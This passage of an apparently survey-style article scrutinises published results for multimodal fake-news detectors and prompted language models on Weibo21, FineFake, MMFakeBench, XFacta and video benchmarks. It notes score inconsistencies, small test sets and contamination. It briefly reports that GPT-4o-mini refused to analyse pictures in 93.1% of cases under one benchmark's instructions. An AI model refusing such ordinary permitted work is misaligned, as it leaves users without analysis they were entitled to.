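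- Replacing the three extra losses with one simple contrastive loss cost 1.5 to 1.9 points.

On Weibo, these reduced versions score between 0.937 and 0.947, around DAMMFND's 0.943. Removing almost any one part therefore eliminates most of RAMM's lead. No version removes all the parts at once, so the ablations don't show how well the language model would do with only a classification layer.

Detection stays nearly as accurate when many of the retrieved posts are irrelevant. When Li, Yu and colleagues replaced 60% of the retrieved posts with random ones, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Weibo and 1.4 points on each of the other two datasets.

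### Topic scores that do not fit the overall scores

RAMM's topic scores need more caution than its overall scores. Lu and Li published a table in the same layout for PANDA, a task-specific network that selects which other topics to transfer knowledge from. The two designs have little in common, and their overall scores differ on every dataset. Yet 13 of their 25 topic scores are identical to three decimal places, including six of the eight for science, health and entertainment.

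On FineFake, PANDA and RAMM have matching scores on six of the seven topics. Chance would normally produce one or two such matches. Only business differs, at 0.843 for PANDA and 0.850 for RAMM. Business makes up about 6% of FineFake, so that improvement should raise the overall score by about 0.0004, but the reported rise is 0.006, about 15 times as much. Yiheng Li is an author of both papers, so someone may have copied scores from one table to the other by mistake, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

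A separate problem with RAMM's Weibo results is that the topic scores imply a lower overall accuracy than the one reported. Society posts make up half of the dataset, and their F1 of 0.937 corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. The other topics' F1 scores correspond to accuracies of about 97% for health, 96% for entertainment and between 92% and 96% for the rest. Weighted by topic size, these average about 94.8%, but the reported overall accuracy is 96.1%. The two figures would agree only if the test set consisted mostly of health and entertainment posts. On Weibo21 and FineFake, the same calculation comes within about half a percentage point of the overall accuracy.

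A detector's topic scores can also average higher than its overall score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Semantics Disagree*, present DMIL, a task-specific network that detects mismatches between individual words and parts of the picture. Its Weibo21 topic scores, weighted by topic size, average about 0.97, but its overall F1 is 0.954. The paper also reports two different scores for the society topic, 99.7% in the table and 97.7% in the text. With the lower figure, the average is still about 0.967.

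### Conflicting results for the same network

Results for the same networks differ more when a different team tests them. Feng and colleagues trained eight earlier detectors and compared them with their own, EGMD (Expert-Guided Mutual Distillation), a task-specific network in which a "teacher" with specialised experts helps to train a smaller "student" for each topic. Feng and colleagues report accuracy by topic, while most other teams report F1. The table combines Weibo21 results from the RAMM and DMIL papers with results from Feng and colleagues, including all the accuracy rows.

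| Detector | Score | Science | Health | Entertainment | All posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAMM | F1 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| DMIL | F1 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| DAMMFND | F1 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| MMDFND | F1 | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.940 |
| MDFEND | F1 | 0.832 | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| EGMD | accuracy | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| DAMMFND | accuracy | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.954 | 0.916 |
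| MMDFND | accuracy | 0.750 | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.887 |

None of the three topics is the hardest for every detector. MDFEND and DMIL score lowest on science, but EGMD scores highest on it. DAMMFND scores highest on entertainment, while RAMM scores slightly lower there than on the other two topics.

The two rows for MMDFND differ greatly. In the RAMM paper, the network scores 0.940 overall and 0.935 on science. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, it averages 88.65%, with 97.37% on military posts and 75.00% on science. They use this 22-point range as their main example of an average that hides failures on particular topics, but if the RAMM paper's figures are right, MMDFND has no such failure on science.

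The choice of score can't explain this. Suppose a science test set has 28 posts, of which 11 are fake, and a detector gets 21 right. Its accuracy is 75%, and its macro F1 is at most 0.75, well below 0.935, no matter how the seven mistakes are divided between fake and real posts.

The teams' choice of posts can't explain it either, at least on Weibo21, where Feng and colleagues use almost the whole dataset, including all 236 science posts. On FineFake, the choice matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues keep less than a third of the posts, and MMDFND's accuracy on them is 84.3%, compared with the 78.9% that Li, Yu and colleagues report on the full dataset. The order of the topics changes too. On the full dataset, MMDFND does worse on health than on entertainment (F1 scores of 0.767 and 0.839), but on the smaller selection it does better on health (accuracies of 95.0% and 87.6%).

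A more likely cause on Weibo21 is the split between training and test posts, which differs between papers. The dataset's creators released an official split with their code, in the repository *MDFEND-Weibo21*. According to *MANTIS* (2026), a paper on testing detectors with altered news, this split has 5,751 training posts, 1,918 validation posts and 1,923 test posts, including some with no definite topic. The test set has 48 science posts and 200 health posts. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) describes the original dataset as having no split and, following an earlier paper, uses nine training posts for every test post. That would leave about 24 science posts for testing.

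Feng and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but it can be partly inferred from their percentages. On science, EGMD's 96.43% and MMDFND's 75.00% fit 27 and 21 correct out of 28. Since there are only 236 science posts in all, the test set must contain 28 of them or a multiple of 28, which rules out the official 48. The same two detectors' scores fit 138 posts on finance and 149 on entertainment. Each of these is about a tenth of its topic, so 28 science posts is much more likely than 56.

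Feng and colleagues write that all the detectors used identical settings, but DAMMFND's 94.12% on science is not possible with 28 posts, because 26 correct gives 92.86% and 27 gives 96.43%. It would fit 16 correct out of 17, or 32 out of 34. DAMMFND's scores on military and education posts also don't fit the test sizes implied by the other two detectors' scores. EGMD's lead over DAMMFND on science may therefore be based on tests with different posts.

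RAMM's science score is also hard to match to the official split. With 48 science posts, 19 of them fake, one mistake gives a macro F1 of about 0.978 and two give at most 0.957. RAMM's 0.962 lies between these, so it must either be an average over several runs or come from another split. Li, Yu and colleagues report using the same partition as MMDFND.

Results on the older Weibo dataset fit the idea that the choice of split affects reported accuracy. It has a standard split of 7,532 training posts and 1,996 test posts, which Lu and colleagues use. The two accuracies reported for MMDFND on this dataset are 91.5% and 93.3%, a difference of 1.8 points, compared with 5.4 points on Weibo21, where teams split the posts differently.

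If several posts repeat the same story, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set, and a detector can then recognise the story without assessing whether it is true. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) avoids this by keeping posts on the same event together in the splits it creates, but it leaves official splits unchanged. Duplicates are a concern in Weibo21, where the evaluation in *MANTIS* had to remove repeated posts, some of them filed under two topics. RAMM may benefit from repeats more than other detectors because it looks up similar training posts.

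Training settings are another possible cause. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every network, which is fair in one sense but can lower the scores of networks whose creators tuned them differently. The high scores for MMDFND come from the MMDFND, DAMMFND and RAMM papers, which share a co-author, Weihai Lu. Wang and colleagues also list MMDFND at 93.7% on science, but they copied that figure from an earlier paper rather than running a new test. The published evidence does not show which of these causes accounts for most of the 18-point difference on science.

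### What 28 posts can show

Even if everyone used the same split, a test on 28 posts would leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate it. For an observed accuracy p on n posts, the 95% interval runs from centre − margin to centre + margin:

```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )          z = 1.96
```

MMDFND got 21 of 28 correct, which gives a centre of 0.720 and a margin of 0.153, so its interval is about 57% to 87%. EGMD got 27 correct, and its interval is about 82% to 99%. The intervals overlap, although the observed scores are 21 points apart.

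Overlap alone does not mean that the two detectors are equally good. If both labelled the same 28 posts, it is fairer to compare them only on the posts where they disagree. If MMDFND also got EGMD's one mistake wrong, they disagreed on six posts, and EGMD was right on all six. If the detectors were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. If MMDFND got that post right, EGMD was right on seven of the eight disagreements, and the probability is about 7%. This is weak evidence that EGMD is better on science.

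MMDFND did best on military posts and worst on science posts. Its 97.37% accuracy on military posts fits 37 correct out of 38, or one mistake, compared with seven on science. For two topics chosen in advance, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.8% that a difference at least this unlikely would arise by chance. But these are the highest and lowest of nine topics, which form 36 pairs, so the chance that some pair would look this different is much higher, up to about 30%.

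Feng and colleagues also describe military news as an informative exception to EGMD's general advantage, since MMDFND is 2.63 points ahead there. By the same arithmetic, that lead amounts to one post, as MMDFND got 37 of the 38 posts right and EGMD got 36.

This analysis treats the percentages as results from one run. Feng and colleagues report averages over five runs, but the scores of EGMD and MMDFND on science, military and education all correspond to whole numbers of posts. Either all five runs gave the same totals or the figures come from one run. Averaging more runs would reduce the randomness from training, but it would not correct for an unusually easy or hard set of 28 posts.

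The official split gives somewhat narrower intervals. The next table treats RAMM's Weibo21 scores as if they were measured on that split, using the number of correct posts that best matches each F1 score. The entertainment row assumes that a fifth of the topic's posts are held out.

| Topic | Test posts | Correct posts | 95% interval for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 48 | 46 | 86% to 99% |
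| Health | 200 | 196 | 95% to 99% |
| Entertainment | about 288 | 278 | 94% to 98% |

All three intervals overlap heavily, so RAMM's results don't show that health posts are easier to classify than science or entertainment posts on Weibo21. Reliably distinguishing 95% accuracy from 98% would take nearly 600 test posts per topic, but Weibo21 has only 236 science posts in total, including those needed for training.

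### Worst-topic accuracy and the gap between topics

An overall average gives little weight to small topics. Science makes up less than 3% of Weibo21, so a detector could get every science post wrong and still have an accuracy of 97%. Feng and colleagues therefore add two measures that treat all topics alike. Worst-topic accuracy is simply the lowest accuracy on any topic:

```
Worst = min over topics d of accuracy_d
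```

The other measure adds up how far each topic's false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR) are from the rates on all posts:

```
FPR = FP / (FP + TN)            FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

FPED = Σ over topics d of |FPR − FPR_d|
FNED = Σ over topics d of |FNR − FNR_d|

Total = FPED + FNED
```

Suppose a detector labels 10% of all real posts fake, but 4% of real health posts and 25% of real science posts. Those two topics would add 0.06 and 0.15 to FPED. A Total of zero would mean that the error rates were the same on every topic, but they could still be high. A detector that guesses at random on every post would also get a Total near zero.

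EGMD and DAMMFND have almost the same average accuracy on Weibo21, at 91.63% and 91.58%, but they differ in worst-topic accuracy and Total. EGMD's lowest topic accuracy is 89.66%, on disasters, and its Total is 0.5415. DAMMFND's lowest is 86.96%, on military news, and its Total is 0.9301. MMDFND's lowest is 75.00%, and its Total is 1.5860. On the smaller selection from FineFake, EGMD's lowest topic accuracy is 84.07%, on society, while DAMMFND and MMDFND both fall to 76.36% on conflict.

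Worst-topic accuracy matters because a user who reads mainly science news gains nothing from good results on celebrity gossip. But it is the least reliable number in the table, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores and the smallest topics have the noisiest scores. DAMMFND's 86.96%, for example, is consistent with 20 correct out of 23 posts, in which case one more correct post would raise it to 91.30%.

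Total is a sum of gaps, so it grows with the number of topics. Weibo21 has nine topics and two error rates, which makes 18 gaps, so EGMD's Total of 0.5415 averages 3.0 percentage points per gap. FineFake has six topics, which makes 12 gaps. EGMD's Total is lower there, at 0.3603, but the average gap is also 3.0 points, so its error rates are about as uneven across topics as on Weibo21.

### Does a shortage of posts cause the weak topics?

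Feng and colleagues suspected that detectors learn mostly from the large topics and do badly on the small ones. To test this, they built Weibo_Balanced, a 13,400-post version of Weibo21 with topics of similar size. They searched for more posts using common words from the small topics, had ten experts label each new post by topic, and removed 988 society posts at random. Each topic now has between 1,282 and 1,627 posts, so the largest is 1.27 times the size of the smallest, compared with 11.08 times in Weibo21.

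| Detector | Accuracy, Weibo21 | Accuracy, Weibo_Balanced | Total, Weibo21 | Total, Weibo_Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EGMD | 91.6% | 92.8% | 0.5415 | 0.3376 |
| DAMMFND | 91.6% | 91.3% | 0.9301 | 0.9293 |
| MMDFND | 88.7% | 91.6% | 1.5860 | 1.1511 |

EGMD's Total fell by 38% and MMDFND's by 27%, but DAMMFND's hardly changed. MMDFND's accuracy on science rose from 75.0% to 91.1%, as expected if it had previously had too few examples. DAMMFND's accuracy on science fell from 94.1% to 87.4%, even though it had over five times as many science posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that uneven topic sizes are a major cause of uneven performance, but that a detector also needs a design that can use balanced data.

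The experiment changed several other things, however. Weibo_Balanced contains 5,314 new posts, so both the training and test material differed from Weibo21's. The share of fakes also fell, from 39% to 20% in science and from 65% to 24% in military news. A detector that labelled every science post real would be 61% accurate on Weibo21 and 80% accurate on Weibo_Balanced. Some of MMDFND's improvement on science could come from the lower share of fakes, or from the new posts being easier.

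Balancing the topics also shrinks the Total for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a detector has exactly the same true error rate e on every topic. Its measured rates will still differ, because each comes from a limited number of posts. With n posts, the expected gap is roughly

```
0.8 × √( e(1 − e) / n )
```

Adding up all 18 gaps gives an estimate of the Total that chance alone would produce. If a tenth of each topic is held out for testing and e is EGMD's overall error rate, the estimate is about 0.70 on Weibo21 and 0.46 on Weibo_Balanced. The small topics have more test posts after balancing, and that alone would reduce the Total by about a third. EGMD's Total fell by 38%, which is only slightly more. Its Total is also below the estimate on both datasets, so the results are compatible with a detector that was already about equally good on every topic before the balancing.

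MMDFND's Total of 1.5860 on Weibo21 is well above the 0.80 or so that chance would produce at its higher error rate, so its performance probably does differ between topics. Its large improvement is the experiment's best evidence that a shortage of posts is a cause, while DAMMFND is the best evidence that adding posts is not enough.

The original Weibo21 results also show that detectors can do well on small topics. EGMD is most accurate on science, the smallest topic, and does worse on society, the largest. RAMM scores almost the same on both, at 0.962 and 0.961.

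Lu and Li tested a related idea, that posts from a large topic can harm detection on a small one. They trained MMDFND on Weibo21 with and without the society posts. Removing those posts raised its F1 on science from 0.935 to 0.942, which Lu and Li present as a clear sign of negative transfer. But changing one verdict on the official 48 science posts moves the score by about 0.02, more than the whole 0.007 improvement. Showing that the society posts do any harm would take many repeated runs, and preferably many more science posts.

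A cleaner test of data volume would keep the test posts fixed and change only the number of training posts. For example, an experimenter could train one detector on all of Weibo21's official training posts and another on 141 from each topic, the number available for science, keeping each topic's share of fakes unchanged. If a lack of science posts relative to other topics causes the weakness, the second detector should have smaller gaps between topics, although its overall accuracy would probably be lower.

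## General-purpose models tested without training

A prompted model's score depends on the knowledge it gained in training, the information it can extract from the post and, in some systems, web search results. The best zero-shot macro F1 on Weibo21 is about 86, compared with 94 to 97 for the strongest trained detectors in the RAMM paper. Many zero-shot scores come from tests on old posts, which may have been discussed in the model's training data.

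### MMFakeBench and its three kinds of falsehood

Early tests usually covered one kind of falsehood at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFAKEBENCH*, mixed three kinds in a collection of 11,000 text-image pairs:

- In 3,300 pairs the text is false and the picture seems to support it. The rumours come from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and ChatGPT.
- In 1,100 pairs the text is true but the picture is edited or AI-generated. One example shows the Queen's face in the Thames.
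- In 3,300 pairs the text and picture do not belong together. Some are out-of-context pairs, and in others a program changed a word or an object.

The other 3,300 pairs are real. Liu and colleagues had 15 models sort the pairs into these four classes, so macro F1 is the average of four F1 scores. GPT-4V had the highest macro F1, with 51.0 on the 1,000 validation pairs and 48.8 on the 10,000 test pairs. The best open model, a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, scored 25.7 on the validation pairs. VILA scored 11.5 with an accuracy of 30.0%, the same accuracy as labeling every pair real. Eighty volunteers, who judged 50 pairs each, scored 35.9.

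Liu and colleagues then split the task into three questions with a system called MMD-Agent. The model checks the text with the help of Wikipedia, then the picture, then whether the two match. This raised GPT-4V's validation score from 51.0 to 61.6. LLaVA's score rose from 25.7 to 36.0 when it answered the questions separately, and to 49.9 when it also wrote out its reasoning and looked up information. Without Wikipedia, LLaVA's F1 on false text fell from 37.6 to 18.0.

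Ai and colleagues tested GPT-4V on the easier task of deciding only between real and fake, where its macro F1 was 72.3 on the validation pairs and 74.2 on the test pairs. With MMD-Agent, the scores were 74.0 and 72.8, so the three questions, which helped GPT-4V name the kind of falsehood, hardly changed how well it told fake from real.

Later results look better than they are. Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, report an F1 of 81.65 for a system that runs on GPT-4o-mini, and they compare it with GPT-4V's 72.3 and 74.0. However, their figure is F1 on fake pairs alone, and GPT-4V's figures are macro F1. MERIT caught 554 of the 700 fake validation pairs and accepted 197 of the 300 real ones, so its macro F1 can be calculated:

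```
F1 on fake pairs = 2 × 554 / (2 × 554 + 103 + 146) = 0.816
F1 on real pairs = 2 × 197 / (2 × 197 + 146 + 103) = 0.613
macro F1         = (0.816 + 0.613) / 2             = 0.715
```

That is slightly below GPT-4V's 72.3. Because 70% of the pairs are fake, a detector that calls everything fake has an F1 of 82.4 on fake pairs, which is higher than MERIT's. A stripped-down MERIT that labeled only 8 of the 300 real pairs as real scored 82.7, which Shopnil and colleagues cite as a warning against relying on F1 alone.

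MMD-Agent was also run on GPT-4o-mini, which makes for a fairer comparison with MERIT. By the same calculation, its macro F1 is 69.8, and its AUC is 0.723 against MERIT's 0.777. This comparison still favours MERIT somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini refused to analyse the picture in 93.1% of cases when given MMD-Agent's instructions.

*Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) reports an F1 of 61.7 for UMFDet, a trained detector, apparently on the real-or-fake version. UMFDet's accuracy is 61.1%, below the 70% a detector would get by labelling every pair fake. None of these later systems clearly beats GPT-4V on macro F1.

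### Weibo21 and GossipCop without labels

In *MRAFnd*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested prompted models on the two Weibo datasets and on GossipCop, an English collection of celebrity news. The table gives macro F1.

| Method | Input | Weibo | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | text only | 75.2 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | text only | 74.7 | 77.5 | 64.2 |
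| LLaVA-1.5-7B | text and picture | 78.0 | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| MRAFnd, running on LLaVA-1.5-7B | text, picture and five similar posts | 84.7 | 86.3 | 72.5 |

GPT-4o scored lower than the much smaller LLaVA, but GPT-4o was not given the pictures. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that pictures help. Because the models also differ, readers cannot tell from the table how much the pictures contributed or which model is better. When Zhang and colleagues ran MRAFnd on several models, GPT-4o did best.

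MRAFnd uses no training or labels. In the first of its three steps, CLIP turns a new post's picture and text into vectors, which MRAFnd adds together with fixed weights. It uses the result to find the five most similar posts in an unlabelled collection.

Second, a language model reads the five posts one at a time and keeps running notes on possible signs of fake news. It then reads them again in reverse order, so that the posts it read first do not dominate. Zhang and colleagues call one pass "affirmative" and the other "negational", but in their formulas both passes use the same prompt and only the order changes.

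Third, two "analysts", separate calls to the model, judge the new post. Each gets one of the two sets of notes and writes a report with a verdict. The verdict stands if they agree; otherwise another call, the "arbiter", reads the post and both reports and decides.

For the post about salt water and gallstones, the first step might find three other home remedies and two hospital announcements, with no labels showing which are fake. The model can detect that the remedies all promise a quick cure and cite unnamed doctors, but it has to infer without labels whether that pattern is suspicious.

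Without the similar posts, macro F1 on Weibo fell by 3.3 points, to about 81.4. That is still 3.3 points above LLaVA alone, so the similar posts account for about half of the improvement. They can also lower performance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 30% of them with random posts, macro F1 fell by 4 to 5 points on average across the datasets, more than it fell on Weibo without any similar posts. RAMM, which is trained, lost only about 1.5 points of accuracy with 60% random posts.

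Zhang and colleagues do not say where the unlabelled collection came from. If it consists of other posts from the same dataset, MRAFnd has access to evidence of how a rumour circulated on that platform, which would give it some of the advantages of a familiar source, even without labels.

All nine methods in the full comparison score between 13.2 and 13.8 points lower on GossipCop than on Weibo21. A gap this uniform probably comes more from the datasets than from the methods. The datasets also differ in language, platform and how their creators collected fake news, so the gap does not show that entertainment is a hard topic.

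### What a web search adds

*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,400 posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025, to test models on events too recent for their training data. The 1,200 real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. Journalists, or X users writing Community Notes (corrections attached to posts), had flagged the 1,200 fake ones. Xiao and colleagues chose real posts that matched the fakes in topic and had similar pictures.

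They tried several kinds of search on 240 of the posts. In the table, "text search" means a Google search for the post's words, and "picture search" means a search for web pages that contain its picture.

| Model | Evidence | Accuracy | Real posts correct | Fake posts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | none | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | text search | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% |
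| GPT-4o | picture search | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 71.7% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | text search | 81.3% | 98.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | none | 60.8% | 76.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | text search | 59.7% | 82.7% | 38.1% |

When given no evidence, GPT-4o and Gemini have almost the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. GPT-4o called half of the real posts fake, while Gemini called a third of the fake ones real. A platform that used GPT-4o this way would wrongly flag a great deal of real news, which the accuracy figure alone would not show.

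The text search helped mainly with real news, which other outlets had usually reported as well. With it, GPT-4o got 56 more real posts right but 17 more fakes wrong. Many of the new mistakes were on out-of-context pairs, where accuracy fell from 93.8% to 77.1% because the search confirmed the text but gave no information about the picture.

Picture search addresses that problem, so Xiao and colleagues combined the two searches and removed results from untrustworthy websites. GPT-4o did best when it analysed each kind of evidence separately before reaching a verdict. On the other 2,160 posts, it correctly classified 87.2% of real posts and 90.4% of fakes, an accuracy of 88.8%. Macro F1 is also about 0.888, because the classes are equal in size and the error rates are similar. With the same evidence, GPT-4o-mini reached 83.0% accuracy and Qwen-VL-7B only 65.0%, so a small model may gain little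 from good evidence.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. News organisations sometimes illustrate a true story with a picture from another event, and GPT-4o called such posts fake. Xiao and colleagues count these as errors but consider the strictness useful.

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the search to the model. GPT-4o plans which tools to use, runs them, summarises the results, reasons about the claim, gives a verdict and writes a justification. If the verdict is that there is not enough information, it returns to planning, for up to three rounds. The tools are web search, image search, reverse image search and a program that estimates where a photo was taken. One check costs about 13 cents and takes about four minutes.

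On VERITE, a set of 1,001 image-text pairs that mostly tests for pictures used out of context, GPT-4o without tools was 78.7% accurate and DEFAME was 83.9% accurate. Without reverse image search, DEFAME's accuracy fell to 73.7%, below GPT-4o's. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that confirming the text can make a model too trusting of the picture. Braun and colleagues also saw DEFAME accept claims as soon as it found any picture that matched the text, even if the claim used a different picture.

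MERIT's web search raised the share of false-text pairs it caught from 68.7% to 84.3%, but lowered the share of real pairs it accepted from 76.3% to 65.7%. In XFacta, search had the opposite effect on real posts. This is likely because XFacta's real posts are major news stories, while many of MMFakeBench's real pairs are ordinary photo captions that no other website would confirm. MERIT accepts a pair only if its search supports the text, so it can reject a true caption that nobody else has written about.

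### Posts from before and after the training cutoff

General-purpose models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which can include fact-checks of the posts in a test. A model trained on the sentence "this photo is from 2015, not from yesterday's flood" can give the right verdict from memory. This test contamination makes a score a poor guide to how the model will do on new posts. A milder version occurs when the training data includes ordinary news reports about the event but not the fact-check. Using those reports is legitimate, but the model would have no such reports from training for a story that broke this morning.

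Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accuracy on XFacta with its accuracy on samples from three older datasets. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before the earliest post in XFacta.

| Dataset | Published | GPT-4o alone | With web evidence | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snopes and Reuters | 2019 | 91.9% | 96.7% | 4.8 points |
| NewsCLIPpings | 2021 | 80.7% | 89.5% | 8.8 points |
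| VERITE | 2023 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 11.8 points |
| XFacta | 2025 | 70.5% | 89.5% | 19.0 points |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can rely on memory for the older datasets, but its separate scores for real and fake posts complicate this. On its own, GPT-4o caught about 90% of the fakes in both the older Snopes and Reuters sample and XFacta. The whole difference was in the real posts, where it got 93.5% right in the older sample and 51% in XFacta. If remembered fact-checks were its main advantage, it should also have caught fewer of the new fakes. It may instead have recognized the older real events and labeled recent ones fake because they were unfamiliar. But that tendency would also lead it to label new fakes correctly without any knowledge of them, which could hide a loss of remembered fact-checks.

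The datasets differ in the kind of fakes they contain as well as in age. A program assembled the mismatched pairs in NewsCLIPpings, so they are unlike the rumours in XFacta.

Braun and colleagues found an apparently much larger drop. GPT-4o alone was right on 78.7% of VERITE but 35.2% of ClaimReview2024+, their set of 300 claims that fact-checkers reviewed after October 2023, 140 of them with pictures. DEFAME was right on 69.7% of ClaimReview2024+.

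Much of the difference between 78.7% and 35.2% comes from the task. VERITE has two possible answers here, and ClaimReview2024+ has four: supported, refuted, misleading and not enough information. "Not enough information" is the correct answer for only 21 of the 300 claims, so a model that gives that answer for events missing from its training data is usually marked wrong.

AVeriTeC, a text-only set of claims from before the cutoff, is a better comparison because it also has four possible answers. GPT-4o scored 62.1% on it, about one point above the 61.0% it would get by always answering "refuted". On ClaimReview2024+, it scored about eight points below the 43.0% it would get the same way. Relative to this baseline, GPT-4o's decline is much smaller than the drop in its raw scores.

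The benefit of search is easier to compare because the same claims are tested with and without evidence. DEFAME beat GPT-4o alone by 8.4 points on AVeriTeC, 5.2 on VERITE and 34.5 on ClaimReview2024+. These results, like those of Xiao and colleagues, suggest that a model needs search most for events after its training cutoff.

A search can bring contamination back if it finds the fact-check itself. Braun and colleagues block the major fact-checking sites for their system, DEFAME, and exclude pages published after the claim when they know its date. Xiao and colleagues exclude the websites used to build their dataset, but describe no date limit. This difference could partly explain why their system reached 91.9% on VERITE and DEFAME reached 83.9%. However, Xiao and colleagues also used only a sample of VERITE and a different way of searching.

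Comparing two models with different training cutoffs would be a cleaner test. Suppose one model's training data ends in October 2023 and another's in October 2024, and both classify posts from before, between and after those dates. If the newer model's lead is largest on posts from the year in between, the extra year of training data is the likely cause, since a generally better model should lead in all three periods. XFacta's posts will become less useful as models train on later data, so Xiao and colleagues use their detector to help find new ones.

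### English, Chinese and Urdu

In *Multimodal misinformation detection across diverse languages using RAG and LLMs*, Harris, Ta and colleagues (2026) report 94.6% accuracy for a prompted system tested in three languages. The system, M&M-RAG, sends the post's text to Google, Bing and Baidu and keeps results from a list of trusted websites. It ranks them by similarity to the post and gives the top five to Qwen2-VL, along with the post's text and picture. The model gives a verdict and an explanation. For Urdu, the system first translates the post and the evidence into English.

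The test posts are English tweets from MediaEval, Chinese posts from Weibo and a new Urdu dataset of 21,715 items. F1 was about 0.94 in each language. Harris and colleagues report a table of accuracies for "cross-lingual" transfer, such as 92% from English to Urdu. But only the prompt and the translation change between languages, so there is no training in English that could carry over to Urdu.

Search contributed fairly little to these results. Qwen2-VL was still 91.2% accurate without it. Removing the structured prompt but keeping the evidence lowered accuracy almost as much, to 91.7%.

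The score of 91.2% without evidence is surprisingly high. Qwen-VL-7B, for which Xiao and colleagues cite the same Qwen2-VL paper, scored 60.8% on XFacta without evidence. Model size could explain part of the difference, but Harris and colleagues do not give the size of their model. Contamination could explain more of it, because MediaEval and Weibo are old, widely used datasets. The datasets may also be easier for reasons unrelated to truth, since the real Urdu items come from newspapers and the fake ones from fact-checking sites.

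The search may also return the very article that debunked a claim, because the trusted websites include Vishvas News, an Indian fact-checking site that supplied some of the Urdu fakes. That is useful to someone asking about an old rumour, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle one that no fact-checker has checked.

The published scores also raise a smaller doubt, because F1 on real posts (0.937) is lower than both precision (0.956) and recall (0.938). On a single test set, F1 always lies between the two. Averaging over three quite uneven datasets could produce these figures, but Harris and colleagues do not say how they combined the results.

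### Newer models

The models in these tests date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Two 2026 benchmarks include newer models, but both use video.

In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos by cutting, reordering or combining real footage, or by adding AI-generated material. The models had to search for related videos and explain what was false. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4% of the false points, but it found all of them in only 43.2% of videos. Claude Opus 4.6 found 58.3% of the points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.9%. Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search, found 57.5% of the points in a sample of 54 videos.

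Yu and colleagues kept only videos that had fooled both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without a search, and explaining a fake is harder than labelling it, so these scores don't estimate how often the models would miss a typical fake. They do show that search has limits. GPT-5.5 found 82% to 99% of the false points when editors had combined several real videos, but only 11% to 17% when the videos contained AI-generated material. It could find the original footage of the combined videos and compare, whereas models often misattributed generated scenes to other real videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7% of 60 authentic videos, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 5.0%.

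*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests whether models can tell real crisis footage from AI-generated clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest macro F1, 62.9, when asked a two-way question. When it gave a rating instead, its AUC was 0.636. GPT-5.5 called almost everything real, so it correctly labelled more than 99% of the real clips but only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency on XFacta, leaning towards "fake". A model's bias towards one answer therefore has to be measured again for each model and task. The two tasks are too different to show that OpenAI's models have become more likely to call content real.

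Gemini's performance also varied with the video generator used to make the fakes. Its average recall over real and fake clips was 74.5% when the fakes came from LTX and 54.3% when they came from Seedance 2.0. Random guessing would give 50%.

None of these tests gives current models' scores on text-image posts by topic, so the models cannot be compared with the trained detectors on science, health and entertainment. Xiao and colleagues labelled every XFacta post by topic to match real posts with fakes, but they published no scores for each topic. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) sorts X posts into 11 categories, including health, science and celebrity news, but it evaluates notes that language models wrote about posts, not their ability to label posts real or fake.

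In the video results by Yu and colleagues, models did worst on daily life and product reviews, and better on incidents and educational videos. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can search for the content, since a named person or a known event gives it something to look up. If the same holds for text-image posts, a rumour about a famous actor should be easier to check than a home remedy from an anonymous account.

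## Tests built for one topic: health, science and entertainment

Misleading health posts tend to work differently from misleading celebrity posts, so a detector needs different knowledge for each. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) compared topics using 26,979 picture posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes. The multimodal language model Qwen3.5 27B labelled how each picture helped to mislead, and human experts agreed with 79% of the labels they checked.

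In health and science posts, the false claim often appears inside the picture, for example in a document. AI-generated pictures are unusually common in posts about science and technology. In posts about celebrities and entertainment, the picture is more often decorative, so inspecting it would not expose the falsehood. Posts about the risks of vaccines use screenshots of news reports more than other posts do, apparently to seem more credible. These comparisons cover only misleading posts, so they do not show which topic is hardest for a detector.

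### Health: wrong mechanisms and unsupported causes

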